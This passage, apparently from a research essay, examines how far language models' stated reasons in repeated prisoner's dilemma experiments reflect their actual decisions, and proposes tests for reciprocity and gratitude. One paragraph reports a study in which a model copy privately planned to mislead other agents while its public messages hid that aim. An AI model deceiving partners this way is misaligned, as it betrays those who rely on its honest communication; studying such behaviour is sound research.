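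GPT-4o mini's explanations are less convincing. In one, it mentioned the 75% chance of the game ending but cooperated because this "could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds". This reason is instrumental but bad, because the expected future was too short to repay the sacrifice. GPT-4o mini may have made that mistake, or it may have had a habit of cooperating and produced an explanation that fitted the instruction to maximise its score. Its behaviour fits both accounts equally well, but taking the explanation literally would lead us to call the model an incompetent egoist.

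Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the explanations are part of the decision, since the model writes them first and they vary systematically with its moves. But a tendency to cooperate could shape both the explanation and the move, so the correlation alone can't show that the explanation is part of the decision. One of their correlations may also come partly from how the explanations were classified. OpenAI's models, taken together, retaliated 76% of the time when their explanation was classified as considering the opponent's thinking, and never when it was not. One of the two classifiers put any reasoning that depended on the opponent's past moves in this category. An explanation that gave the opponent's defection as the reason for retaliating would therefore count, and it would be hard to explain retaliation without mentioning what provoked it.

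Explanations can also repeat lessons from the training data. In the same mistaken passage, Gemini 2.5 Flash called tit-for-tat highly effective in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Payne and Alloui-Cros designed their tournaments to make memorised answers less useful, with random endings and unfamiliar opponents. But the advice to cooperate when many rounds are likely to remain and defect when few are is also in the literature, and a model could apply it without working anything out. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested performed best in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because it is simple or because their training text often discussed it. In repeated versions of less familiar games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round.

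Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the models' reasons, and maximising one's own payoff was among the most common in every setting. Reciprocity appeared occasionally in repeated games, mostly in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not appear when partners changed each round. These classifications don't show how much the models care about reciprocity, because the prompt told them to maximise their points. A model following that instruction would give it as its reason, and could mention reciprocity only as a useful strategy.

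Private reasoning is more revealing when it conflicts with what a model tells others. Kumar and colleagues placed one copy trained on exploitative users in a group with four other agents, and the group had to share a limited resource for twelve simulated months. All 15 groups exhausted the resource. In every run, the copy had privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. Someone who read only its public messages would have been slower to see its intentions. However, the plans don't show what ultimate goal the deception served.

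A stronger test would deliberately induce the mistake that Gemini made by accident. The researcher would insert a false estimate of the remaining rounds into the model's reasoning, then let the model continue. If it cooperates when the estimate is four rounds and defects when it is one, its cooperation depends on expected gain. If it cooperates in both cases, the researcher could then insert a statement that the partner's earlier help was an accident.

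None of these experiments tests gratitude directly. A direct test would require another agent to choose to give up some of its own payoff to help the model, and the model would then need a chance to repay it in an encounter the model knows is their last. The prompt could not include an instruction to maximise anything. The experiment would also need the two controls described earlier, one with a new partner and one in which the benefit came by chance.
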